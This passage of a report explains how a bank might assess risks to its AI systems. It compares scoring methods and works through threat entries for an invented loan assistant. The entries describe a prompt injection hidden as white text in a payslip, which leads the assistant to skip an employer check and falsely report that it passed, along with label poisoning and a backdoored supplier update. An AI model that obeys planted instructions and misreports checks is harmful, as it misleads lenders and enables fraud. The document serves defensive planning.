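Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raise the related objection that methods designed for engineered systems don't adequately account for how terrorists can gather information and study their options before choosing an attack. Fraudsters can do the same. If the bank blocks large gift-card purchases, some thieves will switch to clothes, so the old estimate for clothes will be too low. After adding a control, the bank should therefore revise all its estimates of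 attempts, including those for attacks that the control doesn't stop.

### Ranges and simulation

The figure of 2,000 attempts is only an estimate, so the bank can give each quantity a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value, such as 500 to 8,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% to 8%, and a loss of £500 to £4,500 per success. A program then draws a value from each range, applies a 10% chance that a method spreads, and calculates the year's loss. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the results.

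The figures below assume log-normal distributions, in which a value twice the middle one is as likely as a value half of it. For simplicity, the spreading method still brings 3,000 attempts at 40%:

| | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary fraud | £60,000 | £153,000 |
| Expected loss including a spreading method | £240,000 | £378,000 |
| Loss in the middle year | £60,000 | About £73,000 |
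| Chance of losing more than £1 million | 10% | About 10% |

The expected loss rises because high values add more to it than low values subtract. Four times as many ordinary attempts would increase it by £180,000, while a quarter as many would reduce it by only £45,000.

In the simulation, the 90% range for ordinary fraud runs from about £6,000 to £570,000. If a perfect test established that the success rate was exactly 2%, the range would still run from about £10,000 to £350,000, because the number of attempts and the loss per success would be just as uncertain. The bank may therefore learn more from examining its old fraud cases than from more testing.

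Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an established method, divides risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The frequency depends on how often attackers act and how likely they are to succeed. The size includes direct losses, such as refunds, and later ones, such as fines. People who know the systems and the business estimate a range for each input, so the quality of the results depends on their judgement.

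A bank can compare its FAIR forecasts with what happens later, which works well for frequent frauds but badly for rare events. If the yearly chance that a method spreads is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none will spread in ten years. With a yearly chance of 5%, the chance of ten years without a spread is 60%, and with 20%, it is 11%. The bank therefore could not tell from ten such years which estimate was right.

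### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that converts a likelihood category and an impact category into a rating. The invented bank might use this one:

| Chance per year | Loss up to £50,000 | £50,000 to £500,000 | Above £500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Medium | High | High |
| Above 10%, up to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Up to 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Ordinary fraud is nearly certain and costs £60,000, so it rates "high". The spreading method has a 10% chance and costs £1.8 million, so it rates "medium", although its expected loss is three times as large. Raising its estimated chance to 11% would make it "high" too. A 10% chance of losing £50 million would also rate "medium".

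Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and described mathematical problems like these. According to Talbot (2018), Cox found that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that they do worst when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events are less harmful. In that case, ranking the risks at random can be better. The bank's two fraud risks fit this pattern, and a random ranking would at least have had an even chance of ordering them correctly.

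Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's concern about risk matrices using one for tainted blood, a risk for which they had data from experience. A bank has no comparable record of attacks on AI systems, so it can't easily find out how often its own matrix is wrong.

Talbot acknowledges that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but considers it very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. Those are reasonable grounds for using one to start a discussion. Organisations also use matrices to show that a control has worked, as Pickering notes in *Risk matrices*, but they are much less suitable for that. A control that cut the chance of a spreading method from 10% to 1% would save the bank an average of £162,000 a year, but the risk would still be rated "medium".

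NIST's general guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, is more detailed. Assessors consider attackers' abilities, intentions and targets, along with the organisation's weaknesses. They rate how likely somebody is to start an attack separately from how likely the attack is to cause harm, which matches the first two quantities above. But they can rate everything from "very low" to "very high" and combine the ratings with lookup tables, so the final step has the same problems as any other matrix.

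### Scores for software flaws and agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Assessors record details such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, what privileges the attacker needs, and how much harm an attack could do to the affected system and others connected to it. The base score doesn't account for the number of attacks or the money at stake, so it helps a bank decide which flaws to patch first but not how much to spend. Assessors can also disagree, as they did over EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated "critical" and the US National Vulnerability Database rated "high".

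OWASP has extended CVSS to agents in a system called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. Assessors start with the CVSS score and rate the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten characteristics, including its autonomy, its tools and its memory. They then calculate:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

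AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1. The ten ratings add up to 6.5, and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the value for an attack that somebody has demonstrated. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no effective mitigation, the mitigation factor is 1 and the final score is 7.1, or "high".

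A score like this can help in choosing a defense. Most of it comes from the agent's characteristics, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, over fixing the original flaw. But the score depends very little on whether criminals are using the attack. If they were, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the score from 7.1 to 7.2. OWASP reasons that attackers can quickly adopt a demonstrated attack, since many attacks on agents need only ordinary language.

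AIVSS also separates serious problems poorly. OWASP scores ten example problems, assuming no effective mitigation, and rates seven "critical" and three "high". It advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so a bank with all ten problems would have seven tied for first place. OWASP also sensibly warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. However, the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that have the same weakness. Strong mitigation can lower a score by no more than a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional until organisations supply data from real use.

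### Two methods designed for machine learning

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight security and machine-learning experts to compare features of attacks in pairs, for example by judging which of two kinds of access is harder to get. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider strong. Some evasion and model-extraction attacks ranked as the most severe because they require little from the attacker. Poisoning ranked fairly low because it requires access to the training data. Every customer of the invented bank has that access, so a ranking that experts agree on can still be wrong for a particular system.

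Bitton and colleagues also built a tool that avoids some of this problem by mapping the steps an attacker would need to take in a particular network. They demonstrated it on a simplified example with two routes. In the first, the attacker sends altered inputs straight to the model. In the second, the attacker breaks into a web server, then into the database of training data, and finally poisons the model. The tool multiplies the probability of each step by an impact value:

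first route: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

second route: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

The tool therefore suggests blocking the first route first. The tool is useful because it combines ordinary break-ins with attacks on the model and shows which steps a control would block. But 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 are fixed values for broad categories of difficulty or performance, not measurements from this network.

The ranking also depends on which of two conflicting values is used for an attack with low performance. The worked example uses 0.35, but the published equation assigns 0.71 to such attacks and 0.35 to those with high performance, probably because of a misprint. With 0.71, the second route would score 0.203 and the first 0.201, so the order would reverse. Bitton and colleagues didn't compare the scores with real attacks.

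*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) estimates risk using results from published experiments. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, a particular kind of attacker and the harm that different attacks would cause. FRAME estimates how feasible each attack is, looks up success rates for similar attacks in a database of research papers, and combines feasibility, success rate and harm into a score from 0 to 10. If it finds no exact match, it uses less similar experiments and gives them less weight. Relying on less similar experiments could be a problem for a bank, because 56% of the papers are about computer vision and, as the loan and card experiments showed, results on images don't carry over well to payments.

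Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online shop. The highest-scoring attack on that system, at 5.984, was repeatedly rewriting a review and watching where it appears. The systems' owners agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated FRAME's accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10. But the experts saw FRAME's results before rating it, which may have influenced them, and neither group compared the rankings with later attacks. The experts also suggested a useful extra question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who makes too many.

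FRAME probably exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. If this defence cuts an attack's success rate to 30%, FRAME multiplies the old risk score by 0.3, so a score of 6.0 becomes 1.8. But the old score already includes the original success rate. If that rate was 60%, the defence has halved the risk and the new score should be 3.0. FRAME's printed formula for impact also gives greater harm a lower value, the opposite of what the text describes. A bank should check either method by hand on a simple case before relying on its results.

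### Numbers or words?

The methods need different inputs and suit different decisions:

| Method | Main inputs | Check against real outcomes | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Categories of likelihood and impact | Little rigorous research, according to Cox | Which risks to discuss first |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Ratings of attackers, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | Depends on records kept by each organisation | Which threat scenarios to examine |
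| CVSS | Features of a software flaw | The base score makes no forecast of attacks to check | Which flaws to patch first |
| AIVSS | A CVSS score and ten ratings of the agent | OWASP still needs data to calibrate it | Which of an agent's powers to restrict |
| FAIR | Ranges for frequency and loss | Each organisation can compare forecasts with losses | Whether a control is worth its cost |
| Bitton and colleagues | A map of the network and its flaws, with fixed probabilities | None, only a demonstration | Which step of an attack to block |
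| FRAME | A questionnaire and published success rates | None, only the opinions of owners and experts | Which attacks to test first |

Critics worry that numerical estimates look more precise than they are. The bank's expected loss of £240,000 depends on a guess that a method has a 10% chance of spreading. At 5%, the expected loss falls to £150,000, and at 20% it rises to £420,000. Schneier (2008), in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, argued that security specialists often lack the data to manage risk well. A reader replied that large organisations already track breaches and investigate their causes. That is fair for ordinary card fraud, but less so for attacks that a bank has never recorded.

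Describing the risk in words doesn't remove this uncertainty. Two managers might both call the risk "medium" when one has 5% in mind and the other 20%, and never discover that their estimates of the yearly loss differ by £270,000. If they give numbers instead, they can see that they disagree, and the bank can later compare their estimates with events. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) makes a similar point about scoring, that simple models can do better than intuition if someone checks their predictions against reality.

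The bank may be able to decide without a precise estimate. If the £50,000 defence would halve the chance that a fraud method spreads, it would pay for itself when the chance without it is above about 5.6%, because half of 5.6% of £1.8 million is roughly £50,000. The manager who believes 5% should reject the defence and the one who believes 20% should buy it, so they can concentrate on whether the true figure is above or below 5.6%. They could ask other banks how often a fraud method has spread in the past few years. The bank might reasonably buy the defence even at 5% if a loss of £1.8 million would threaten its survival.

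## How would a cybersecurity chapter set out the assessment?

A bank can easily lose track of the estimates behind a decision, such as whether to buy the £50,000 defence, if they exist only in one analyst's spreadsheet. A risk framework usually records such estimates in chapters, one for each kind of risk. A chapter on attacks against AI systems needs nine parts, ordered so that each builds on the earlier ones. For example, the bank can't estimate the harm from an attack until it knows which service depends on the system.

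Suppose the invented bank also has a loan assistant. All the figures for it are illustrative. Applicants upload payslips and bank statements. The assistant, a language model with a few tools, extracts each applicant's income and debts from these documents, asks the employer to confirm the income, sends the figures to the bank's credit model, and drafts a decision. A loan officer then approves or changes the draft. The bank receives 2,000 applications a month, about 100 each working day, and approves 1,200 of them. It built the credit model itself and retrains it every three months. The assistant runs on servers the bank controls, and its supplier sends an update each month.

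### The nine parts

| Part | What it must contain | A vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and owner | The systems and threats it covers, and one senior manager who can stop each system | "All AI. Owner: Technology" |
| 2. Inventory | The exact versions of models, data and prompts, plus tools, credentials and suppliers | "Uses a leading language model" |
| 3. Service and tolerance | The service customers would lose, and how much disruption the bank will accept | "Business critical" |
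| 4. Threat scenarios | Attacker, access, method and consequence | "Data poisoning: considered" |
| 5. Controls and evidence | Each control, with the date and result of its last test | "Robust guardrails in place" |
| 6. Ratings | Estimates before and after controls, with reasons | "Inherent high, residual low" |
| 7. Treatment | An action, a person and a date | "Continue to monitor" |
| 8. Detection, fallback and recovery | The warning sign, the way to work without the system, and the way to get a clean version back | "Restore from backup" |
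| 9. Triggers | Events that reopen the assessment | "Reviewed annually" |

An entry such as "robust guardrails in place" is hard to challenge because it is often true and too vague to disprove. Anyone with the test records can check a specific entry, such as "30 of 300 planted instructions succeeded on 3 September". An empty box is less misleading than a vague entry, because readers can see that the work still has to be done.

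Banks can draw some entries from the guide that comes with the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The guide gives examples of controls and of effective evidence for each of the framework's objectives, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. KPMG helped to write the framework.

### Scope, owner and inventory

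The loan assistant's owner should be the head of personal lending, who is responsible for the loans, rather than the technology department. In guidance on AI agents published on 24 November 2026, the FCA said it expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their part of the business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms must also show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need in real time and under stress. The firm and its managers remain responsible even if a supplier runs the agent.

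The owner shouldn't also judge whether the controls work. The FSB considers it essential to keep testing, risk management and audit separate from the development team. At the hypothetical bank, the validators and security staff would test the assistant, and the head of personal lending would have to act on their findings.

The scope should also list what the chapter leaves out. Here the chapter covers deliberate attacks on the assistant and the credit model. Errors in either model that no attacker caused belong in the bank's chapter on model risk, and AI-written phishing emails belong in its general cyber chapter.

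The inventory for the loan assistant might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Credit model, version 14. Assistant's language model, supplier's release 6.2 |
| Data | Five years of loans, with repayment labels from the collections team, which chases late payments |
| Prompts | Instruction file 31, with all earlier versions kept |
| Tools | Open this applicant's documents, request an employer check, call the credit model, save a draft |
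| Credentials | One account, which can open only the current applicant's file |
| Suppliers | The assistant's supplier, and the company whose language model it adapted |

Credentials are the passwords or keys that a program uses to identify itself. The inventory should record what each credential gives access to and who can replace it, but never the passwords or keys themselves, because anyone who stole the inventory could use them.

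The FSB recommends keeping old versions of prompts so that a firm can go back to an earlier set-up. If a supplier controls the prompts, the firm may need a contract requiring the supplier to share information promptly. The FSB also describes banks that list the tools each agent can use. Some banks "certify" an agent for particular uses, so that other departments can reuse it within the same limits. This saves work, but an agent that is safe with staff documents may not be safe with documents from strangers, so the bank should record on the certificate who can write the text the agent processes.

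Inventories go out of date quickly because employees start using tools without permission and suppliers add AI features to products the bank already has. Some large banks check suppliers' release notes for these features, according to the FSB. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026) reports that the UK's draft cyber guidance encourages firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of digital assets and dependencies.

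### How much disruption the service can take

UK regulators call the most disruption to an important service that a firm will accept its "impact tolerance". Firms often express it as a length of time, such as five working days without loan decisions. A time limit works for an outage but not for a poisoned credit model, which keeps producing decisions on time.

The Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), published jointly with the PRA and FCA, encourages firms to learn from how others respond to cyber incidents. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), the most mature firms have considered measuring tolerance by value and volume. The regulators saw these practices mainly at large, complex firms, but measuring by volume would help any lender whose model can fail while still running.

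The invented bank therefore sets three limits for its loan service: five working days without decisions, 500 applications waiting, and 100 loans approved because of an attack. The poisoning of the credit model would count only toward the third limit.

### A grid for finding threats

To avoid forgetting a type of attack, the bank can go through each stage of the system's life and ask how someone could damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability:

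| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Who could copy applicants' records? | Who could add false records or change labels? | Who could delete the data needed for retraining? |
| Training | Could the model memorise personal details? | Could someone plant a backdoor through the data or code? | Could bad data make the model too inaccurate to use? |
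| Storage and supply | Who could copy the model? | Who could change its weights, prompts or thresholds, or tamper with an update? | Could the supplier withdraw it? |
| Operation | Could answers reveal the model, a person's presence in the training data, or another customer's file? | Could someone submit altered figures, planted instructions or false reference documents? | Could floods of queries or long documents stop it, or fill the officers' queue? |
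| Retraining and updates | Does the new version reveal more than the old one? | Could undetected attacks become training data? | Is there a working version to go back to? |
| Retirement | Who still has copies, logs or keys? | Could someone bring back an old, unsafe version? | Will the records needed to review past decisions survive? |

Each cell needs either a scenario or a written reason for having none. For example, the bank could reasonably write that outsiders can't extract the credit model directly, because applicants receive only a decision and can apply only once every three months. That reason would no longer hold if a comparison website started sending the bank thousands of test applications.

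Some attacks fit in several cells. For example, a backdoor in a supplier's update enters during supply and takes effect during operation, when the trigger appears. The bank should record such an attack once, under the stage where the attacker first acts.

For ideas, the FSB points firms to the OWASP lists, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the NIST taxonomy. UK firms can also use a library of disruption scenarios from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of public authorities and financial firms. The library's 2026 edition added scenarios involving AI. In the one the FSB describes, a criminal uses AI to get past a firm's controls and create false staff accounts. This attack uses AI rather than targeting it, so the scenario wouldn't help the bank plan for a poisoned model.

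### Three completed entries

Each entry begins with a threat scenario, then records what the invented bank knows and will do about it. The bank rates an expected loss below £20,000 a year as low, from £20,000 to £100,000 as medium, and anything higher as high. It also estimates a plausible bad case, and if that exceeds one of the service's limits, the entry goes to the directors whatever its rating.

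| | Instructions hidden in a payslip | Poisoned repayment labels | Compromised supplier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and access | An applicant who can upload documents | A bribed employee in collections who can edit labels | Criminals in the supplier's network who can alter an update before the supplier signs it |
| Method | White text tells the assistant to skip the employer check and report that it passed | The employee marks 80 defaulted loans from one broker as repaid | The altered model leaves out debts when a payslip names a certain employer |
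| Consequence | The bank lends on a false income | The next credit model approves the broker's risky applicants | The bank lends to people who can't repay |
| Grid cell | Operation, integrity | Data collection, integrity | Storage and supply, integrity |
| Inherent risk per year | 60 attempts × 50% × £6,000 = £180,000 (high) | 10% × 150 loans × £8,000 = £120,000 (high) | 4% × 180 loans × £8,000 = £57,600 (medium) |
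| Controls and evidence | Text filter and officer's review: 30 of 300 attacks succeeded on 3 September | A second employee approves label changes: 20 of 200 changes lacked approval in August | Officers recheck 5% of approved loans: all 60 checks done in September |
| Residual risk per year | 60 × 10% × £6,000 = £36,000 (medium) | 4% × £1.2 million = £48,000 (medium) | 4% × £306,000 = about £12,000 (low) |
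| Bad case after controls | 80 loans | 150 loans, so it goes to the directors | 60 loans |
| Treatment, owner and date | Run the employer check outside the assistant. Head of loan systems, 15 December | Compare all labels with the payment ledger. Head of credit data, 31 January | Accept until the contract renewal on 30 June. Head of personal lending |
| Warning sign | A file contains text that isn't visible on the page | The predicted default rate for one broker's applicants falls by more than half | A debt on a bank statement is missing from the draft |
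| Fallback | Officers read documents themselves and use the credit model | Officers use a fixed scorecard | Officers read documents themselves and use the credit model |
| Recovery | Search stored payslips for hidden text and reopen those loans | Find a clean version, correct the labels and retrain | Reinstall an earlier release and replace its credentials |
| Reassess when | The bank finds 15 attempts in a month | Collections changes its software | The supplier changes its language model |

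The poisoning entry depends on how few labels the employee needs to change. Suppose the training data contains 500 loans from the broker, of which 100 defaulted, a rate of 20%. The bank refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 10%. If the employee relabels 80 of the defaults, the apparent rate drops to 20 in 500, or 4%, and the next credit model is likely to approve similar applicants.

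A digital signature doesn't prevent the supplier attack, because the supplier signs the altered update itself. The bank's recheck limits the loss but doesn't make the attack less likely. Suppose the criminals take out 30 loans a month and could otherwise continue for six months, and that an officer who rechecks one of these loans will spot the missing debts. If officers recheck a random 5% of approved loans each month, the chance that they pick at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. On average, the bank would find the scheme after about 38 loans, at a loss of £306,000. The chance of missing it for two months, or 60 loans, is about 5%.

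Accepting a risk is a legitimate treatment if a named person accepts it and the acceptance has an end date. Without an end date, people soon forget the risk.

### How one control changes a rating

In the payslip entry, the assistant both requests the employer check and reports the result, so hidden text can make it skip the check and report that it passed. The bank could instead have an ordinary program contact every employer and block the draft until the employer replies. Hidden text could still mislead the assistant, but it couldn't change the program.

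| Controls | Success rate | Expected loss per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | £180,000 | High |
| Text filter and officer's review | 10% | £36,000 | Medium |
| The same, plus an employer check outside the assistant | 2% | £7,200 | Low |

The new control saves an average of £28,800 a year, but some honest applicants will wait longer and some employers won't answer. Until the bank has tested the control, the 2% success rate is only a forecast and the rating should stay at medium. If 6 of 300 new attacks succeed in the test, the true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be as high as 4.3%. The expected loss would then be about £15,500 a year, which is still low. The testers should also try to fool the new program, for instance by setting up a false employer with a working telephone number.

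The bank should also test the officer's review, not just record that it exists. *Financial Services and AI* (2024), by FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share threat information, describes having a person treat AI output as a recommendation as highly effective. The bank could plant 50 errors in draft decisions and count how many the officers correct. If they correct only five, the review deserves little credit in the residual rating. The FCA's examples of good practice from October 2026 include meaningful human oversight that is more than a "box-ticking exercise", according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026).

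### Who can stop the system, and what happens next

Switching off the loan assistant could itself push the service past its limits. A&O Shearman advises firms to decide in advance who can authorise this, how quickly they can do so outside working hours, and when to tell the board. At the invented bank, the head of personal lending could name a duty manager who may stop the assistant on a Saturday without waiting for proof of an attack.

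The bank also needs to know how long its fallback will last. With the assistant, ten officers can each handle ten applications a day, enough for the 100 that arrive. Without it, each handles six, so the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches the limit of 500 after 12.5 working days. If a safe replacement would take 20 days, the bank needs more officers or must stop accepting some applications. It should try the fallback for a day, because officers who have used the assistant for two years may not manage six applications a day without it.

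If a supplier is compromised, A&O Shearman notes that a firm must decide whether to cut the connection before an attacker can use it, and work out how long it can manage without the supplier. The firm may have to decide about the connection while the supplier is still sending every customer the same holding statement. For the invented bank, cutting the connection would cause little disruption because the assistant runs on the bank's own servers and would miss only updates and support. A bank whose supplier hosts the model would lose the assistant at once.

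Someone must also decide whether the bank has to tell its regulators. New UK reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains that operational incidents include those that compromise the availability, integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data about a customer or other outside user. False repayment labels could therefore count even if the service never stopped. If the incident meets a regulator's threshold, the firm must normally send a first report within 24 hours of deciding the incident is reportable, or within four hours if the firm is a payment service provider.

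Mondaq also reports that firms don't have to report near misses. This seems to conflict with Legal 500's account of the FCA's October remarks, which included near misses involving AI. The bank should ask the FCA about this before writing its procedure.

### Finding a clean model

Owners of ordinary software can often recover by restoring a backup that they know is correct. With a poisoned model, nobody knows at first which backups are correct. Suppose that on 30 November, before the bank has introduced its ledger comparison, a validator notices the broker's low predicted default rate. The bank stops using the credit model, cancels the next retraining, and copies the data, models and logs so that nobody can overwrite the evidence. Its records show that the first false label dates from 12 March:

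| Version | Trained on data up to | In use | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 31 December | January to March | None found |
| 12 | 31 March | April to June | Yes |
| 13 | 30 June | July to September | Yes |
| 14 | 30 September | From October | Yes |

Version 11 appears to be the last clean one. But investigators may not have found every false label from before 12 March, the date of the earliest one known, so they should also compare the labels used to train version 11 with the payment ledger. A&O Shearman warns that AI tools used in an investigation can make mistakes, and that early accounts tend to become the official record. A mistaken start date could lead the bank to restore a poisoned model, believing it to be clean.

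The bank must then check that nobody has altered version 11, by comparing its digital fingerprint with a copy stored elsewhere. It also needs the matching code, data fields and decision threshold, because an old model can fail if the bank has since changed how it records income. Even if version 11 works, it is 11 months out of date, so the bank should test it on recent loans with verified repayment records before choosing between it and the fixed scorecard.

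To retrain the model, the bank rebuilds the labels from the payment ledger, which the collections team can't edit. It should start from scratch instead of continuing to train version 14, because further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove what a model has learned from poisoned data. Even with correct labels, the attack will still affect the new data, because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to and so has no outcomes for honest applicants whom the poisoned versions refused.

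The bank would handle the assistant differently. After a compromised update, it would reinstall an earlier release with that release's prompts and filters, and replace any credentials the bad release could have used. Hidden text in a payslip would require no change to the model's weights, because the attack is only in the uploaded document. The bank would keep the assistant switched off until it had a control that blocked the text.

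### Reviewing decisions already made

The poisoned versions were in use for eight months and scored 16,000 applications. To isolate the effect of the poison, the bank can retrain versions 12, 13 and 14 with the same code and records but correct labels, then compare each original with its corrected version. Rescoring the applications with a new model wouldn't isolate that effect, because newer data would change some decisions even without an attack. If the training method involves randomness, small differences can arise by chance, so the bank should repeat the retraining a few times.

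Suppose the poisoned and corrected versions disagree on 480 loan applications. The poisoned versions approved 300 that the corrected ones would have refused, and refused 180 that the corrected ones would have approved. Two officers who each review six applications a day would need 40 working days to review them all. They could start with loans that the bank has approved but not yet paid out, because it can still stop those.

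The bank should handle the 300 approvals carefully, because only 150 went to the broker's associates and the rest went to honest people who happened to resemble them. It can't treat these honest borrowers as criminals or demand early repayment just because its model was wrong, but some may have loans they can't afford and need help. It should offer the 180 refused applicants a new decision, though some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

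Rescoring wouldn't find loans obtained through hidden text in payslips, because the false information is already in the figures the credit model received. Officers would have to compare the visible text in the original documents with the assistant's notes. The bank can do this only if it has kept the documents, the notes and the version of the assistant that produced them.

### When to reopen an entry

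An annual review is a useful fallback, but with monthly updates, an entry could be wrong within weeks. Any change that calls for new tests, such as a new tool or a retrained model, should also prompt a review of the entries it affects. The FSB recommends checking whether controls still work after relevant anomalies and near-misses.

Numerical limits help because people can argue about what counts as an anomaly. The payslip entry assumes 60 attempts a year, or five a month. If attempts were independent, 15 or more in a month would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 months. The bank should therefore reopen the entry if it finds that many. Someone may have shared the method, or the filter may have become better at finding attempts.

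Changes in how people work should also reopen the entry. If managers let the assistant send refusals without an officer's approval, they have removed a control even though the model is the same. A missed treatment date should reopen the entry too, since the bank may have accepted the current risk only because it expected the control to be in place by then.

### A separate chapter or entries in the existing ones?

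The bank could instead spread these entries through chapters it already has. Hidden instructions would go under cyber risk, false labels under data, the credit model's errors under model risk, and the bad update under suppliers. The owners of those chapters know their controls and have budgets for them. A separate AI chapter could duplicate their work, or become a document that only the AI team reads.

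Several frameworks favour building on existing policies and frameworks. KPMG describes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework as a "supplement – not a replacement" for a firm's existing risk management. Megas and colleagues likewise don't intend their profile to replace other frameworks. The FSB recommends adding AI to existing policies where they are adequate, and improving them or writing new ones where they aren't.

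But four owners could each see only part of an attack, as the validators and the security team did with the forty accounts. Expertise is also scarce, so the four owners are unlikely to all know how a backdoor works. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables mentioned bottlenecks in AI skills as one possible reason for caution in risk departments.

A short separate chapter is therefore the better choice for a bank with several important AI systems. It should contain the inventory, scenarios, ratings and recovery plans, and link to the existing chapters for detailed rules on passwords, suppliers and data. The sequence would also fit the UK's draft cyber guidance. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and A&O Shearman, the guidance's chapters after the general principles include governance, identification and assessment, protection, detection, and response and recovery. For a bank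 with one low-risk chatbot, a few entries in its cyber chapter could be enough.

### Counting each loss once

To avoid double counting, the bank records each loss in one entry with one figure, and other chapters link to that entry without repeating the figure. To decide which chapter the entry belongs in, the bank can ask whether the same attack would have worked if the bank had used ordinary software or a person instead of a trained model. If so, the loss belongs in an existing chapter.

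A forged payslip with no hidden instructions could fool a human officer, so it belongs in the fraud chapter. An update that only copies applicants' documents to a criminal's server could arrive with any software, so it belongs in the supplier chapter. An update that makes the language model ignore debts belongs in the AI chapter, even though it came by the same route. If one update did both, the bank would record the loss from the exposed documents in the supplier chapter and the loss from the bad loans in the AI chapter.

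Banks also need to avoid counting a control twice. This error is more dangerous because it makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the officer's review alone would halve the inherent loss from hidden instructions, from £180,000 to £90,000. If the cyber chapter and the model chapter both count this review, someone who combines them could halve the loss twice and report £45,000.

As long as no loss is counted twice, the bank can add up the expected losses, even if some attacks are related. For the three entries, the residual expected loss totals about £96,000 a year. The bank shouldn't add up the bad cases and present the sum as a typical bad year, because losses would reach that level only if all three bad cases happened in the same year.

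### A version for small firms

A small lender that buys a loan assistant and receives 50 applications a month doesn't need 18 grid cells or a simulation. It could answer six questions on one page:

| Question | A usable answer |
|---|---|
| Who can switch it off, and how? | The lending manager, from the settings page. The deputy has access too |
| Who can send it text, and what can it do without a person? | Any applicant. It can save a draft but can't approve a loan |
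| What is the worst it could do in a month? | Lead us to approve ten bad loans, costing about £50,000 |
| Who can change its data or software? | Only the supplier, which must tell us before each update |
| What did we test, and when? | 20 payslips with hidden instructions on 4 May. Two worked, and the manager will ask the supplier for a fix by 1 June |
| How do we work without it? | By hand. We tried it for a day in March |

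Because the test was small, the true success rate could still be about 14% even if all 20 payslips had failed. The lender should therefore keep having a person compare each payslip with the draft, which is practical at 50 applications a month.

Small firms can get help with the rest of the assessment. FS-ISAC offers a workbook that firms of any size can adapt to assess generative AI suppliers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, UK regulators recommend that firms outside the scope of the draft guidance consider the NCSC's Cyber Essentials, its early-warning service and cyber insurance. An insurance policy might cover only break-ins and stolen data, so a lender should ask its insurer whether it also covers loans made because someone gave a model deceptive inputs.

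If the supplier won't answer the lender's questions, the FSB suggests testing the system further, having people supervise it more closely, or limiting it to less important uses at first. If none of these brings the risk to an acceptable level, the lender may decide not to use the system. A small lender can go without it more easily than a large bank, because it can still process every application by hand.
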